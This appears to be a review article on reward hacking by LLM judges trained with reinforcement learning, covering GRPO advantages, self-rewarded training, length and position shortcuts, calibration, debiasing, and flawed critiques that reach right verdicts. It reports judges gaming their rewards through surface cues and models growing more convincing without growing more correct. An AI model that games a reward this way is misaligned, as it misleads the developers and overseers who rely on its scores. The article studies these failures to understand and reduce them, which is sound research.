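# Reward hacking by judge models trained with reinforcement learning on their own verdicts

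## What is a judge model, and what does it mean to train one on its own verdicts?

A judge model is a language model that grades the answers of other language models. A pairwise judge reads two answers to the same question and returns a verdict on which is better, and some designs also allow a tie. A pointwise judge reads a single answer and gives it a score. Many recent judges write out their reasoning before giving a verdict.

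Developers increasingly train judges with reinforcement learning. The model produces many outputs, a rule gives each output a number (the reward), and training makes the high-scoring outputs more likely. Nobody can write down good judgement as a rule, so developers reward something they can compute, such as agreement with a label, a decisive score, or agreement among the judge's own verdicts. A judge can learn to earn more reward without judging better. Researchers call this reward hacking, and it can also harm other models that learn from the judge's verdicts.

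### Why developers train judges, and how

*J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes judging as part of every stage of model development. During training, the judge's verdict serves as the reward for another model. Once a model is in use, a judge can pick the best of several candidate answers, a role that the survey *LLMs-as-Judges* (2024) calls a verifier. On benchmarks, a judge stands in for human graders. A program can check a sum or test code, but no such check exists for an essay or advice. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), a report on a language model for Indian languages, gives this as the reason for building a judge.

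At first, developers prompted a capable model to act as judge. They then turned to supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce judgements from another source. *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026) lists several judges of 7 to 33 billion parameters that learned this way from a stronger model or from human votes. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports that direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse outputs, came next, followed by reinforcement learning. By September 2026, Hong, Yu and colleagues, in *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation*, called reinforcement learning on correct verdicts the dominant approach.

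Judges are trained with reinforcement learning rather than imitation partly because a preference dataset typically records which answer won but not the reasoning behind the choice. Reinforcement learning needs only that label, whereas imitation needs reasoning to copy. *Think-J* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) gives this as its motive for using reinforcement learning. It also observes that developers had tested most imitation-trained judges on data much like their training data, and that these judges did less well on broader benchmarks. *JudgeLRM* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) found that imitation helped least in domains where judging takes the most reasoning, though the trend line is fitted to only five domains and explains about half of the variance.

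Huang and colleagues compared the methods on the same base models and preference data. With Llama3-8B-Instruct, imitating bare verdicts gave 54.6 per cent accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test for judges. Imitating verdicts together with reasoning gave 74.8 per cent, and their own method gave 84.1. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct the figures were 83.5, 79.8 and 85.3, so their method's gain over imitating bare verdicts was much smaller. The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because Huang and colleagues report the better of two variants, one of which combines imitation with DPO on fixed examples instead of rewarding fresh verdicts.

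Developers often combine imitation with rewards. *CompassJudger-2* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) trains its judge to imitate model-written judgements that reached the labelled verdict, and adds a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trains its judges to imitate a stronger judge, then trains them with reinforcement learning before using them to reward other models in training.

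### One training step

The usual algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical reasoning. Huang and colleagues illustrate its effect on a judge with an example in which the task is to list 9.01, 9.9 and 9.11 in descending order. The first answer, "9.9, 9.11, 9.01", is correct and is labeled as better. The second is a tidy full sentence that wrongly puts 9.11 first.

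The judge reads the question and both answers and samples, say, eight separate chains of reasoning, each ending in a verdict. Suppose that five choose the first answer and three fall for the tidier sentence. Each of the five earns a reward of 1 and each of the three earns 0. GRPO then converts every reward into an advantage, a measure of how much better that output did than its siblings:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

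The mean reward is 5/8 = 0.625, and the standard deviation is the square root of 0.625 × 0.375, about 0.484. A right verdict gets (1 − 0.625) / 0.484 = +0.77, and a wrong one gets (0 − 0.625) / 0.484 = −1.29. The algorithm raises the probability of every token (a word or piece of a word) in the five right outputs and lowers it in the three wrong ones. A limit on the size of each update and a penalty for drifting from a reference model keep the change small.

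The same formula gives quite different pressures as the judge improves:

| Right verdicts out of 8 | Group mean | Standard deviation | Advantage if right | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | 0.500 | 0.500 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 5 | 0.625 | 0.484 | +0.77 | −1.29 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1.000 | 0 | 0 | none in the group |

In the last row, every output did equally well, so there is nothing to learn from. (Implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), which also uses groups of eight, tracks the share of such groups for this reason.

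Two properties of this step matter for reward hacking. First, every token in an output receives the same advantage. If one of the five right outputs chose the first answer because it was shorter, that reasoning gets +0.77 like the rest of the output. Second, only differences within the group count, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) stresses, and dividing by the standard deviation removes their scale. A secondary reward term that looks like a tie-breaker can therefore dominate the training signal when the verdicts agree. If all eight verdicts are right but the secondary term adds 0.2 to four of them, the mean is 1.1, the standard deviation is 0.1, and the advantages are +1 and −1, exactly as if four verdicts had been right and four wrong.

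### Two ways to train on one's own verdicts

The step above is label-rewarded training, in which the judge learns from its own verdicts but the label comes from outside. Hong and colleagues write the reward as 1 if the verdict equals the label and 0 otherwise. The possible verdicts may include a tie or "unclear".

Labels that come from outside the judge can still be wrong. In *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model*, two models write the candidate answers and a third chooses between them. This produced 98,327 labelled pairs in Hindi, Telugu, Tamil and Malayalam, and nobody has yet checked the resulting judge against the preferences of human speakers. A judge whose reward is based on labels cannot change them, but it can exploit any regularity in how they were produced and any extra term that the developers put in the reward.

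In self-rewarded training, the reward comes from the model's own verdicts instead of a fixed label. One common rule rewards each verdict that agrees with the majority. In the same eight samples, five of the verdicts favor the first answer, so those five get a reward of 1 and the other three get 0. The advantages are again +0.77 and −1.29, but they would be the same if the second answer were better, and training would then reinforce the mistake just as strongly. The average reward is highest when all eight samples agree, whichever answer they agree on. *JURY-RL* (2026) identifies the main risk of rewarding agreement as the model settling on a popular but wrong answer, often through superficial cues such as formatting.

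While majority voting rewards the verdicts themselves, other self-rewarding methods reward the answers that the verdicts favour. This also changes the judge, because the same model writes and judges the answers. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) had Llama 2 70B write four answers to each prompt and score them out of five. They used DPO to train the model to prefer its highest-scoring answer to its lowest-scoring one, then used the updated model as the judge in the next round. By their measurements, the model improved at both following instructions and judging. Before these rounds, however, they had trained it to judge using 1,630 evaluations that they kept because they agreed with human rankings.

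Many systems mix the two sources of reward. *AudioRSI* (2026) trains a model that reasons about audio and uses a copy of the same model as critic. The critic compares each chain of reasoning with the others in its group, scoring 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. The reward gives equal weight to the average of these scores and to the correctness of the final answer. The survey *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (2026) describes judge training whose targets come from ground truth, from a second model that judges the judgements, or from a majority of the judge's own attempts. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports that long training on rewards from model judgements makes reward hacking more likely, and that sparse true labels reduce the problem.

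So self-rewarded training has the same weakness as training on any imperfect reward, and a second one because the judge helps determine the reward it is trained to maximize.

### What counts as reward hacking

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. They compare two rewards: the true one, which expresses what the designer wants, and a proxy, which is what training actually measures. A policy is a way of behaving, and J is the average reward it earns. The pair of rewards is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

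J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

Moving from π to π′ increases the proxy reward but decreases the true reward. The paper's example is a robot that should clean three equally important rooms but earns reward only for the attic. If it switches from cleaning the bedroom and kitchen to cleaning only the attic, its proxy reward rises from 0 to 1 while its true reward falls from 2 to 1.

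Suppose the longer answer is labelled the winner in 80 per cent of a judge's training pairs, but length is unrelated to quality in the pairs the judge sees later. A judge that assesses both answers and is right 75 per cent of the time, both in training and later, earns an average reward of 0.75. A judge that always picks the longer answer earns 0.80 in training but is right only half the time afterwards. Picking the longer answer is a shortcut, meaning a rule that lets the judge earn reward on the training data without assessing the answers.

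Skalse and colleagues also proved that, over the set of all stochastic policies, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if both rank every policy identically or one of them is constant. This result establishes when hacking is possible, but it can't be used to predict whether a particular training run will find the bad policy. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) therefore defines hacking relative to a base policy. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under that policy, and hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leaves the true reward below the base policy's level. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this definition as less strict than that of Skalse and colleagues. For a judge, the natural base policy is the model before reinforcement learning.

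Both definitions require the true reward to fall, but in work on judges "reward hacking" often also covers cases where it merely fails to rise. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained models against their own verdicts on school mathematics problems. The share of answers that passed the judge rose from 0.72 to 0.94, while true accuracy stayed at 0.20. Zhou calls this reward hacking, and the wider usage seems right because a score that rises while nothing improves misleads anyone who relies on it.

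Unlike an ordinary error, a shortcut gains reward, so training strengthens it. A judge that picks the wrong answer because a proof is too hard for it loses reward, and training works against the mistake.

When another model learns to fool the judge, that model is doing the reward hacking, not the judge. In the Indian-language project, developers trained a model against the finished judge, and its compliance with the requested script on tasks that called for English fell from 98.6 to 24.5 per cent, often because it copied the source text instead. Such failures are informative about the judge's quality, but the judge received no reward for them. The distinction is harder to draw when one model both answers and judges, as in Zhou's experiment.

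### Belief, confidence and calibration

Many judges report how sure they are of a verdict, or give each answer a score, and the gap between the scores suggests how sure they are. A judge's belief, p, is the probability that its verdict is right, given the evidence it has. Its stated confidence, c, is the probability it reports for that verdict. If a judge picks the first answer, the evidence makes that verdict right with probability 0.7, and the judge reports 0.9, then p = 0.7 and c = 0.9.

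Calibration is how closely a judge's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Out of 100 verdicts given with a confidence of 0.9, a calibrated judge gets about 90 right. If only 70 are right, the judge is overconfident. Calibration is different from skill. A judge that is right 60 per cent of the time and reports 0.6 on every pair is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help distinguish its right verdicts from its wrong ones.

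The Brier score measures the error of a single report as (c − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. A confidence of 0.9 costs 0.01 when the verdict is right and 0.81 when it is wrong. With a belief of 0.7, reporting 0.9 costs on average 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25. Reporting 0.7 costs 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. In general the expected cost is

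p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = (c − p)² + p(1 − p),

which is smallest when c = p. A reward with this property, under which a judge does best on average by reporting its belief, is a proper scoring rule. The Brier score becomes one when the judge earns its negative.

A judge's confidence has practical value because its verdicts are often used as rewards to train another model. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), a model trained for 100 GRPO steps on rewards from a calibrated judge solved 76.8 per cent of a set of mathematics problems, compared with 72.2 per cent before training and 76.9 per cent when the rewards came from the answer key. With rewards from an ordinary judge built on the same underlying model, the figure was 75.5 per cent. The 1.3-point difference between the two judges has a 95 per cent confidence interval of −0.5 to 3.1, so the result does not establish that calibration helped.

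### What the judge controls

A judge under training can change its verdict, its stated confidence and its written reasons, and in self-rewarded training it can also change the target. Each allows a different shortcut. The verdict can follow a surface feature, such as length or position, that happens to correlate with the label. If the reward favours boldness, the judge can state more confidence than it has. If the reward depends only on the verdict, the judge can receive full reward for a correct verdict supported by wrong or irrelevant reasons, which is known as spurious correctness. And when the target comes from the judge's own verdicts, the judge can increase its reward by making those verdicts easier to agree with.

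## What can a judge learn when only correct verdicts are rewarded?

If a judge is rewarded only for matching the label, a shortcut earns reward as often as it predicts the label correctly. For example, if the longer answer is the labelled winner in 65 per cent of the training pairs, a judge that always picks the longer answer is rewarded on 65 per cent of them.

A competent judge also gains from favouring longer answers. Suppose it gets 90 per cent of verdicts right on half of the pairs, but can't tell which answer is better in the other half. If it guesses on the hard half, its average reward is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.70. If it instead picks the longer answer there, and that answer is better 65 per cent of the time, the average rises to 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.65 = 0.775. On later data where the longer answer wins only 35 per cent of the time, the same habit lowers the average to 0.625.

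Suppose the longer answer is better in 65 per cent of pairs. Let q be the probability that the shorter answer is better, judging by the contents alone, and assume that length adds independent evidence. By Bayes' rule, the odds in favour of the shorter answer are then q/(1 − q) × 0.35/0.65, which fall below 1 whenever q is below 0.65. So a judge that maximises its average reward chooses the longer answer even when the contents favour the shorter one, if it is less than 65 per cent sure. This happens more often when the pairs are harder. *Making Bias Non-Predictive* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) makes the more general point that the optimal policy may exploit a cue that predicts correctness even weakly.

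Longer answers are sometimes better because they contain more, so a judge isn't always wrong to use length. *Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses "bias" only for verdicts that shift with an irrelevant feature while the quality of the answers stays the same.

### Length and formatting

In preference data, an answer's length often predicts whether it was preferred. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found that preferred answers in clinical data were systematically longer than rejected ones, even where the extra length brought no gain in safety. The pattern can also reverse. In two automatically built training sets described in *Atomic Consistency Preference Optimization for Long-Form Question Answering* (2025), the preferred answers were generally shorter in the set for the model Phi-3 and longer in the set for Llama3. A judge trained on one set could learn a length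 rule that fails on the other.

Much of the evidence that models pick up such cues comes from reward models that output a single score without written reasoning. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) measured a correlation of 0.533 between a standard reward model's scores and answer length, although the training data had no explicit preference for length. Its own method lowered the correlation only to 0.468. Length therefore accounts for 28 per cent of the variance in scores before the correction and 22 per cent after it (the squares of the correlations).

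A correlation between length and score can't show how much of the preference for longer answers is bias, because those answers may have been better. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) avoids this problem by rewriting an answer to change its length but not its content, then comparing the scores. The benchmark RM-Bench offers another check by controlling for style. Many reward models perform close to chance on its hard pairs, according to *SteerRM* (2026).

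Zhou and Huang's group tested both reward models and judges that write out their verdicts. They started from human-labeled pairs of answers and had a language model rewrite both answers, removing a feature such as length or attractive formatting from the better answer and adding it to the worse one. A stronger model then checked that the better answer was still better. To test the effect of order, they moved the better answer from first place to second. The table gives the percentage of initially correct verdicts that became wrong.

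| Judge | Length | Formatting | Order | All twelve cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.2 | 22.1 | 9.6 | 10.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.5 | 17.6 | 7.9 | 11.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 41.2 | 22.4 | 45.8 | 22.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 36.2 | 42.2 | 30.0 | 26.9 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 66.0 | 41.1 | 52.8 | 35.2 |
| Prometheus-7B-V2.0 | 51.2 | 53.2 | 30.8 | 42.4 |

Prometheus, a model fine-tuned for judging, did worst overall. But the figures for the strongest judges overstate their bias, because some verdicts changed in the other direction. Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed 384 verdicts from right to wrong and 291 from wrong to right. GPT-3.5-Turbo changed 1,087 from right to wrong and 118 from wrong to right, a clear shift towards the cue.

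None of this shows that reinforcement learning creates the bias. Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on ordinary labelled pairs, first with a short round of imitation and then with GRPO, which rewarded correct verdicts. The model's sensitivity to the twelve cues fell from 26.9 to 20.7 per cent, so most of the bias remained. How much training should change the bias depends on how well each cue predicted the labels in those pairs.

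### Traces of how the pairs were made

Because human labels are expensive, many developers build pairs of answers where they already know which is better. The procedure that makes one answer worse may also leave recognizable traces in it.

Whitehouse and colleagues trained their judge, J1, on 22,000 synthetic pairs of this kind. About 17,000 start from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. A language model produced the worse answer in these pairs by writing a "noisy" variant of the user's instruction and answering that instead. The other 5,000 start from MATH, a set of mathematics problems, and the worse answer is a sampled solution whose result doesn't match the known one.

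The WildChat procedure might let a judge find the winner just by checking which answer matches the instruction. For example, if a user asks what to pack for Norway in winter, the noisy variant might ask about Norway in summer. The resulting answer could be accurate and well written but fit the wrong request. Checking for this mismatch is part of good judgement, but it gives no practice in weighing two answers that both address the question. Whitehouse and colleagues report no test of this possibility.

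Results on other data suggest that J1 learned more than this. PPE Correctness contains about 12,700 pairs of answers to questions with checkable solutions, written by four models. Training raised the 8-billion-parameter judge from 54.7 to 59.2 per cent on these pairs and the 70-billion-parameter judge from 65.7 to 72.9. On PPE Preference, where the labels are human votes on chatbot answers, the smaller judge rose from 56.4 to 60.3, but the larger one only from 65.9 to 66.3. The larger judge's gain is small given that the training set consisted mostly of chat prompts. The constructed pairs may be the reason, or there may have been little room to improve, since the far larger DeepSeek-R1 reached only 68.0.

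Benchmarks can also contain traces of how they were built. For *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used different prompts to have Claude Opus 4.6 write legal work at three quality levels, after an experienced attorney had compared several ways of inducing the differences. Because the prompts set the intended order, the researchers could compare two evaluation methods without using either to define quality. But any consistent difference between the prompts' outputs other than quality would also help a judge recover that order. The paper also warns that raters may agree with one another because they rely on the same surface cues.

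Sometimes the prompt explicitly names the source of an answer. Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025), in *The Silent Judge*, attached invented labels to 100 pairs of answers to everyday questions. GPT-4o chose the first answer in 72 per cent of pairs when that answer was dated 2025 and the second 1950, and in 42 per cent when the dates were swapped. Labelling one answer as an expert's and the other as from an unknown source moved the rate by 18 points. The judge's explanations never mentioned the labels, which is a problem for rewards based only on the verdict. These judges had been given instructions but not trained on verdicts, so the result shows a bias that a judge may already have when such training begins.

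### Why balanced data leave a position bias

Developers can perfectly balance the order of presentation as a cue, since every pair can be shown in both orders. If the better answer comes first in half of the pairs, a judge that always picks the first answer earns an average reward of 0.5, the same as guessing. Yet position bias survives training on such data. The table shows results for four versions of the 8-billion-parameter judge on PPE Correctness, in percentages. "Right in both" is position-consistent accuracy, the share of pairs that a judge gets right in both orders. A flip is a verdict that changes when the answers swap places.

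| Training | Right, first order | Right, swapped order | Right in both | Flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.7 | 54.1 | 30.2 | 44.1 |
| Each pair in one random order | 58.3 | 57.6 | 38.3 | 36.7 |
| Each pair in both orders | 59.2 | 58.4 | 39.1 | 36.8 |
| Both orders, reward only if both verdicts are right | 58.4 | 58.2 | 43.9 | 28.7 |

The judge is 59.2 per cent accurate, but it gets only 39.1 per cent of pairs right in both orders. More than a third of its verdicts depend on which answer it reads first, even though its prompt tells it to ignore order and length.

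Showing the judge each pair in both orders made almost no difference compared with using one random order, because random order already makes position uninformative and each order is still rewarded separately. When the judge can't assess a pair, picking the first answer earns 0.5 on average, the same as any other guess. Since the reward doesn't favor one guess over another, a position habit that the model already has can persist on these pairs, where it affects the verdict.

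### Rewarding verdicts that survive a swap

The last row of the table comes from a stricter reward. Whitehouse and colleagues put both orders of each pair of answers in the same training batch and gave a reward of 1 only when both verdicts were right. A judge that always picks the first answer is right in one order and wrong in the other, so it averages 0.5 under the ordinary reward and 0 under this one.

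Other rules fare differently. Keep the assumption that the longer answer wins 65 per cent of the time, and let it hold equally for easy and hard pairs:

| What the judge does | Average reward, each order separately | Average reward, both must be right |
|---|---|---|
| Always picks the first answer | 0.50 | 0 |
| Tosses a coin each time | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Always picks the longer answer | 0.65 | 0.65 |
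| Gets half of the pairs right in both orders, picks the first answer otherwise | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Gets half of the pairs right in both orders, picks the longer answer otherwise | 0.825 | 0.825 |

A judge that goes by length is perfectly consistent, so the stricter reward doesn't penalize it. The stricter reward even strengthens the incentive to use length. A judge that switches from position to length on the pairs it can't assess gains 0.075 under the ordinary reward and 0.325 under the stricter one. It is not known whether J1 shifted toward length, because the experiments with this reward measured accuracy and flips but not reliance on length.

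Much of the gain came from more consistent verdicts rather than more accurate ones. Compared with ordinary training on both orders, flips fell by 8.1 points. The share of pairs the judge got right in both orders rose by 4.8 points, while the remainder, essentially pairs it got wrong in both, rose by 3.3, from 24.1 to 27.4. So when the judge stopped flipping, it settled on the right answer only about three times in five, and its accuracy in a single order didn't improve.

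On JudgeBench, a harder set of 350 pairs, the stricter reward did better. Position-consistent accuracy rose from 42.0 to 45.4 per cent, a gain of only about twelve pairs. Flips fell from 27.7 to 26.0 per cent, so the share of pairs judged wrong in both orders also fell.

Whitehouse and colleagues trained their main judges on both orders of each pair, with the ordinary reward. Using a larger model helped more than the stricter reward had helped the small judge. At 70 billion parameters, J1 got 61.2 per cent of PPE Correctness pairs right in both orders and changed its verdict on 21.9 per cent when the order was swapped.

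They also tried other rewards on the smaller judge. A bonus for correct formatting lowered accuracy on PPE Correctness from 59.2 to 58.3. Having the judge score each answer, and rewarding it when the labelled winner scored higher, gave 59.7. Adding a penalty for wrong verdicts barely changed PPE Correctness, at 59.1, but it raised JudgeBench from 42.0 to 44.9 and lowered both RM-Bench, from 73.4 to 70.8, and FollowBenchEval, a test of detailed instructions, from 48.3 to 42.0.

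That penalty should have had no effect under the usual GRPO formula, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the wider gap between 1 and −1. If J1 used this formula and nearly every output contained a usable verdict, the differences roughly show how much results vary between training runs. FollowBenchEval has only 205 pairs, which may explain its six-point drop. Either way, a gap of two or three points between reward variants is weak evidence that one is better.

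### Scoring one answer at a time

A pointwise judge can't prefer the first answer, because it sees only one. Whitehouse and colleagues trained such a judge on the same pairs. It scores each answer separately from 0 to 10, and the two outputs earn a reward of 1 if the labelled winner has the higher score. (A tie presumably earns nothing, which discourages ties even when the judge sees no difference.)

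On PPE Correctness, the 8-billion-parameter pointwise judge ranked 53.8 per cent of pairs correctly and tied on 9.4 per cent. The pairwise judge with the stricter reward got 43.9 per cent right in both orders and flipped its verdict between orders on 28.7 per cent. The pointwise judge's lead comes from leaving fewer pairs undecided. If each tie or flip counts as half right, the pointwise judge scores 53.8 + 4.7 = 58.5 and the pairwise judge 43.9 + 14.4 = 58.3. Scored the same way, the 70-billion-parameter judges get 71.9 for pointwise and 72.2 for pairwise. On JudgeBench, again with half credit, the pointwise judge leads by 61.7 to 58.4 at the smaller size, and the pairwise judge leads by 70.3 to 68.3 at the larger size.

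A pointwise judge is the better choice when each pair can be judged in only one order, because it avoids the position bias that would stay hidden in a pairwise judge. Both designs allow other shortcuts. A pointwise judge that scores longer answers higher would still earn 0.65 in the example above.

### Making the cue uninformative

If a cue earns reward because it predicts the label, an obvious remedy is to remove that correlation from the data. Suppose the longer answer wins in 650 of 1,000 pairs. A developer could discard 300 of those 650, leaving 350 pairs in which the longer answer wins and 350 in which the shorter one does. A judge that always picks the longer answer would then earn 0.5 on average.

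Wang and colleagues tested this idea with a cue they could control exactly. They took questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge, each with one correct and one incorrect option, and added a claim such as "90% of people choose" one of the options. The claim favoured the correct option in half of the questions and the incorrect option in the rest. The researchers trained small Qwen3 models with GRPO on 4,637 questions. These models chose between answers to factual questions rather than comparing free-form answers as a judge does. Wang and colleagues leave judging to future work.

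Even with balanced data, a judge rewarded only for accuracy produced results indistinguishable from those of the untrained model. J1's position bias also suggests, though less starkly, that a judge can keep a bias when training doesn't reward it.

The full method therefore also changes the reward. A correct answer earns 1. When the claim is false, a correct answer earns a further γ₁, and an answer that follows the claim loses γ₁. When the claim is true, a correct answer earns no bonus, and a wrong one loses γ₂. Correct formatting also earns a small reward.

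Wang and Zhao's group argue that the best policy under this reward is to ignore the claim entirely, which is exactly true only if γ₂ = 2γ₁. When the claim is false, being right instead of wrong raises the reward by (1 + γ₁) − (−γ₁) = 1 + 2γ₁. When the claim is true, it raises the reward by 1 − (−γ₂) = 1 + γ₂. If the first amount is larger, a model that has no idea of the answer does best by opposing the claim. Their version of GRPO subtracts the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation, so this difference remains in the training signal.

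The method worked well on the cue it targeted. On 432 questions from subjects outside the training set, the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy under a false majority claim rose from 70.1 to 83.3 per cent. Its accuracy under a true claim also rose, from 83.8 to 91.9 per cent, so the model hadn't learned to oppose majorities.

Other cues gave mixed results. The model had never trained on irrelevant information that pointed to one of the options, yet training raised its accuracy from 45.9 to 85.0 per cent when such information pointed to the wrong option. When the information pointed to the right option, accuracy was 77.5 per cent, below the 84.4 per cent without any cue. A slight tendency to choose against the cue would explain this pattern, though other explanations are possible. The model also remained biased towards the first option. It was right 90.4 per cent of the time when the correct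 option came first and 40.9 per cent when it came second, compared with 93.2 and 47.7 per cent before training.

Wang and colleagues also tested training without this balance, using only false claims. The share of answers that stayed the same after a false claim was added rose from 63.6 to 84.2 per cent, but the share that stayed the same after a true claim was added fell from 90.4 to 71.2 per cent. The model had learned the reverse shortcut of treating the answer in a majority claim as wrong.

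The same risk applies to a method for training actual judges. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o write extra losing answers that contained subtle mistakes and a prominent cue, such as a confident tone, and left the better answers unchanged. They then used GRPO to reward correct verdicts on both these pairs and ordinary ones. Sensitivity to the twelve cues was 10.8 per cent, compared with 20.7 per cent after the same training without the extra pairs.

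But in the extra pairs, the added stylistic cue is always on the worse answer. Before training, the judge was right on 71.8 per cent of the original benchmark pairs and 61.4 per cent of the versions with added cues. After training, the figures were 72.1 and 77.4 per cent, so the judge went from doing worse on the versions with cues to doing better on them. This could happen if the judge had learned to treat the cue as a sign of a bad answer, or if the rewriting made the worse answers easier to spot. The benchmark can't separate these explanations for stylistic cues, because it also puts them on the worse answer. Pairs with the cue on the better answer could separate them.

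The extra pairs also lowered agreement with the labels, from 53.4 to 49.7 per cent on JudgeBench and from 61.8 to 59.3 per cent on RM-Bench. One extra pair for every four ordinary ones was enough to produce the gain in robustness, and adding more did not reduce sensitivity to the cues any further. Agreement on RMB, another general benchmark, fell steadily from 61.6 per cent with no extra pairs to 53.2 per cent with equal numbers of extra and ordinary pairs.

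Training on ties can weaken a judge's reliance on a cue, such as length, without teaching it that the cue is bad. When two answers are equally good and one is longer, the correct verdict is a tie, so a judge that may declare one earns no reward for choosing the longer answer. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) applies this to preference training. Earlier methods train on many constructed ties, whereas this one selects from a fixed pool the ties that should most reduce reliance on irrelevant features.

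Balancing and penalties both require developers to know which cue to target. Wang's group acknowledge that their guarantee covers only the cue they inserted, and that the data may contain other shortcuts. Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, try to avoid that requirement. They treat each text as the product of hidden factors, some relevant to quality and some not, and prove that under their assumptions one can recover the relevant factors even without a proxy for the irrelevant ones. They report that reward models trained with the recovered factors rely less on spurious cues in both synthetic and real data. These results don't show whether the approach would work for a judge that writes out its reasoning and learns by reinforcement.

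## Does rewarding the judge's reasons close the gap?

Balancing the data works only against cues that developers have thought of. A more general remedy is to reward the judge's written critique as well as its verdict, so that the judge has to name the real flaw in the losing answer and can't rely on length or position alone. Several papers from 2026 train judges this way and report that it improves them. Some of the judges also learned to earn the new rewards without judging better.

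### Why a right verdict is weak evidence of sound reasons

Suppose a judge chooses between two verdicts. Half of its critiques are sound and always lead to the right verdict, while the other half are flawed and lead to it half the time, as a coin flip would. Then 75 per cent of the verdicts are right, and a third of those follow a flawed critique. In mathematics, a flawed solution rarely reaches the correct number. If half of the solutions are flawed and one in a thousand of those reaches the correct number, only about one right answer in a thousand comes from a flawed solution.

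Developers who train models on mathematics often drop multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, or rewrite them so that the model must supply the answer itself. Developers can't do this for a pairwise judge, because its task is to choose between two answers. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* bases its case on this contrast.

When the reward depends only on the verdict, GRPO also rewards flawed critiques that happen to reach the right one. If four of eight sampled critiques are sound and reach the right verdict, and two of the four flawed ones also reach it, six outputs earn a reward of 1 and two earn 0. Each output with the right verdict then gets an advantage of +0.58, and each with the wrong verdict gets −1.73. Training therefore reinforces the two flawed critiques that reached the right verdict as strongly as the four sound ones.

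Flawed critiques still average below zero in this example, since (2 × 0.58 − 2 × 1.73)/4 = −0.58. So luck alone makes training noisier but doesn't push the judge towards bad reasons. The greater danger is a flawed critique that reaches the right verdict as often as a sound one, for instance because it follows a cue that predicts the label. Both then earn the same reward on average, so the judge loses no reward by skipping the checks.

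### Measuring the reasons

HelpSteer3 is a collection of preference pairs with the human annotators' written reasons. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* used Gemini 2.5 Pro to compare those reasons with the critiques of several judges. When a 7-billion-parameter RM-R1 judge trained on label rewards gave the right verdict, its critique failed to match the human reasons 44.24 per cent of the time. The figure was 33.62 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 26.10 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, right answers with invalid solutions were very rare for every model.

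Part of this difference may come from the measure. If an answer is both inaccurate and too long, and the annotator mentioned only the inaccuracy, a judge that mentions only the length fails even though its criticism is true. The researchers checked their method by hand on 49 critiques. Gemini agreed with them on 45 when it compared the main points of each critique with the human reasons, but on only 36 when it had to decide whether the critique was correct without seeing those reasons. For GPT-5 mini, the cheaper model that they used during training, the figures were 42 and 24.

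Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, define the rate of this failure, spurious correctness, as

spurious correctness = right verdicts with reasons that fail the check / all right verdicts.

The check tests whether the judge identified the decisive factors given in a reference explanation written by Gemini 3 Pro. For HelpSteer3, Gemini merged the annotators' own comments into the reference. RewardBench 2 and PPE Preference have no such comments, so Gemini received the label and had to explain why the labelled winner was better. If a label is wrong, the reference justifies the worse answer, and a judge passes by giving the same justification.

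Gemini 3 Pro also did the grading, so its own rate of 5.6 per cent on HelpSteer3, the lowest of any model, means little. Human annotators who repeated 53 of its gradings largely agreed with it (an F1 score of 0.90), but they too judged consistency with the reference. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate was 12.4 per cent by this measure, less than half its 26.10 per cent in the earlier test on HelpSteer3. The rate depends heavily on the method used to check the reasons, so comparing judges under the same check is more informative.

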